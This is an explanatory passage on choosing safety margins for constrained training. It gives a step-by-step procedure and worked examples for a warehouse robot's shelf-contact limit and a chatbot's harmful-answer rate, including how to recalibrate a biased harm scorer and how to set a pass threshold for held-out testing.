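There are no known equations of motion for a conversation, so a chatbot's filter is usually a harm classifier. If the classifier misses the same kinds of harm as the scorer used to train the model, it will pass the same harmful answers. The filter therefore needs its own labelled test data.

### A decision procedure

1. **Name the unit that the requirement covers.** If it is a single episode or answer, change the constraint before considering a margin. If it is the average of one released model, continue.
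2. **Estimate the bias in the cost measure.** Compare it with careful labels or real measurements, then recalibrate it or shift the limit.
3. **Estimate the variance between runs.** Train several models, test each one on many episodes and subtract the test noise. If a few runs fail completely while the rest are safe, repair the training method or plan to discard the failures.
4. **Check the slack.** Train one model for safety alone. If the likely margin is more than about half the slack, try steadier training first.
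5. **Choose a margin.** Compare the reward it would lose with the expense of the training runs it would save.
6. **Retrain and test.** Use the new limit and fresh test data, and decide in advance what to do if the model fails.

### A cheap robot policy

Suppose a warehouse robot may touch shelves at most 10 times per shift on average. The requirement applies to one policy's average, so an expected-cost constraint is appropriate. Comparison with a real robot shows that the simulator misses 0.5 contacts per shift, so the limit on contacts recorded in simulation should be 9.5.

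The team doesn't need to know the variance in advance because it can train ten policies at 9.5 and test each on 10,000 simulated shifts. If contacts vary between shifts with a standard deviation of 5, each policy's mean has a standard error of 0.05. If the team spreads a total risk of 5% over the ten tests, a policy passes when it averages at most 9.37 contacts.

If the policies' true averages have a standard deviation of 1, about 45% of them will pass, and the chance that none of the ten does is about 0.3%. The team can release the most productive policy that passes, after a final trial on the real robot. The team needs no margin for variation between runs, and the safest policy matters only if all ten fail.

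### A language model with only one training run

Suppose a company requires that at most 5% of a chatbot's answers to a defined set of risky prompts are harmful, and it can train the model only once. Because the limit is on the share of harmful answers, training should constrain that share rather than the mean harm score. The company labels answers from several stages of training and recalibrates the scorer as the model changes.

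The company can't measure the variance between runs of the large model. Harm rates across five smaller models have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, which gives a prediction margin of 2.335 × 0.6, or 1.4 points. Because the large model may vary more, the company rounds the margin up to 2 points and trains to a limit of 3% instead of the required 5%. The extra 0.6 points are a judgement, with no statistical guarantee. A small model trained only for safety reaches a harm rate of 1%, which suggests 4 points of slack, enough for the 2-point margin. A second limit, on refusals of harmless prompts, keeps the model from becoming too cautious.

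The large model passes if at most 4.4% of its answers to 4,000 held-out prompts are harmful. If its expected rate of harmful answers is 3% and it varies as much as the small models, it has about a 98% chance of passing. If it varies twice as much, the chance is about 88%. A tighter limit makes sense here because the chance would be only about 20% without a margin.

If the model fails, the company can keep its old model in service while it adds a calibrated filter or resumes safety training from a saved checkpoint. It can then test again on new prompts. The company should also check which stage of training is expensive. If only the initial training on large amounts of text is, the company may be able to repeat the safety training with several seeds and choose among the results, as with the robot.
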